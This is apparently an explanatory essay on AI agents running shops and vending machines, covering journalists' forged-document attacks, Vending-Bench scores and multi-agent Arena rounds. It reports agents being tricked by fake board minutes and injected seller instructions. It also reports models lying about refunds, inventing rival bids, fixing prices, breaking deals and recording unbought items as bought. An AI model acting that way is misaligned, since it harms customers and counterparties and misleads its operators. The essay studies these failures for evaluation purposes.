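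After a week, the journalists got the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent. For a while it rejected requests for price cuts and special orders. Then the reporter with the Soviet story returned with a forged document describing the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for Journal employees. She also presented fake minutes in which a board of directors suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making sales. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

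The second version was harder to exploit because persistent asking no longer seemed to be enough. The attack that worked required more preparation, but not much effort, since a language model could write the documents. Like the newer versions of KataGo, the agent resisted a familiar attack and lost to a new one, although here nobody had trained it on the first attack. The reporter attacked the agent's beliefs about who had authority over it. If the board really had ordered the shop to stop charging, obeying would have been correct.

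Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the agent may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, had filled up. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. Both may be true, but any shop that stays open for months will build up a long history.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later test that went better. Shortly before a Fortune conference at the start of June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for attendees. One editor forged a letter on hotel notepaper telling Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, and Vendo rejected it. It also turned down requests for firearms and marijuana. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and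 had to order everything the night before the event.

The article doesn't name the model that Vendo used, so we can't attribute the result to a particular improvement. The refusals also concern goods that a cautious model would decline to buy for anyone, and they don't show whether someone could have talked Vendo into a bad price. Lukas Petersson, the co-founder and chief executive of Andon Labs, told Fortune that he didn't think people could run the vending machine much better. Petersson builds such systems, and his opinion mainly concerns everyday trade.

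### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, which can put different models in the same situation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a $500 starting balance into just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500, according to Futurism. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 by July. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the best of these models earned less than a fifth of that.

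These totals combine many skills, so an agent could raise its score by stocking better while still paying dishonest suppliers. Andon Labs examined dealings with suppliers separately when it tested Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the model sent fraudulent wholesalers about 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.8 was also worse at honest bargaining, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

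Anthropic's training for Opus 4.7 included a component on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic left that component out for Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour. According to a post copied on Backlist, Anthropic explains the drop in the technical report it published with Opus 4.8, and one of the model's failings was weakness against adversarial agents.

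The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is probably the most informative in the vending experiments. Opus 4.8 was better in most other respects but lost far more to fraudsters, apparently because its training hadn't included practice against them. This suggests that general competence isn't enough to protect an agent. But at its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 also produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, which filled its context window and forced it to summarise its history more than twice as often. With less reasoning it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Forgetting therefore explains part of the gap, and the missing training may explain much of the rest.

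The agent failed mostly because it believed that fraudulent suppliers were real. Nothing in Andon Labs' description suggests that Opus 4.8 had circular preferences.

Andon Labs had caught Opus 4.7 and other recent Claude models lying about refunds they hadn't paid and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. It found neither behaviour in Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices with competitors, but less often. So the training that made a model harder to cheat may also have made it more willing to cheat others. An agent can learn to check a supplier's claims without learning to make false ones, but training that rewards only profit encourages both, so a developer who wants an agent that checks claims but doesn't lie has to penalise lying separately.

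### When the other party is also an agent

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can send each other messages, goods and money. A round in July 2026 matched Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each agent knew that the others were AI systems, but not which models they were.

All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed.

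Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller that undercuts the others by a cent gets almost every sale. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a week. If all three sellers keep to the agreement and share the sales equally, each makes 100 × $0.65, or $65. If one charges $2.14 and takes every sale, it makes 300 × $0.64, or $192, and the others make nothing until they respond.

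The other two agents lost sales because they wrongly expected Sol to keep its word. A readiness to agree may have contributed to this belief, but an agent with perfectly consistent preferences would have lost just as much if it had believed the same thing. The deal would also be illegal in most real markets, and customers would have been worse off if all the agents had kept it.

Sol finished the round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (Opus 5 earned $11,182 in the version without competitors, a figure some reports mistakenly give as its result in this contest.) Kimi K3 may have done badly because the others took advantage of it or because it ran its machine less well, and the final balances aren't enough to tell which.

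In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents look for businesses and the businesses' agents reply with offers, the customers' agents showed a different weakness. They strongly tended to accept the first offer that arrived, so a business gained far more by answering quickly than by making a better offer. This resembles the position bias found in preference tests, and it is inconsistent because the same two offers lead to different choices when they arrive in a different order. A seller could exploit it by replying quickly with a high price. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attempt to manipulate it that the researchers tried, while some other models sent all their payments to a seller that had put instructions to the buyer in its messages.

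Bargaining skill matters even when neither side cheats. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had language-model agents negotiate the sale of consumer products. Some models got much better deals than others for the people they represented, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. A buyer whose agent pays $900 for a laptop that a better negotiator would have got for $800 has lost $100. But the agent may have preferred the laptop to the $900 at every stage, in which case making its preferences more consistent wouldn't have saved the money.

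A weak negotiator may also face increasingly skilled opponents. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a June 2026 test in which Fable 5, another Claude model, falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented rival bids, broke agreements with competing agents and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

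An agent's losses therefore depend on the other party's ability as well as its own. If buyers' and sellers' agents improve together, an agent could get better at spotting last year's tricks and still lose as much as before. Researchers can't detect this in a simulation with fixed suppliers, because the simulated fraudsters don't learn from the agents they meet. To measure safety against someone who searches for weaknesses, researchers would need to let the dishonest supplier practise against each new model before the test, as the KataGo researchers did with their opponents, and then measure how much the model could lose.
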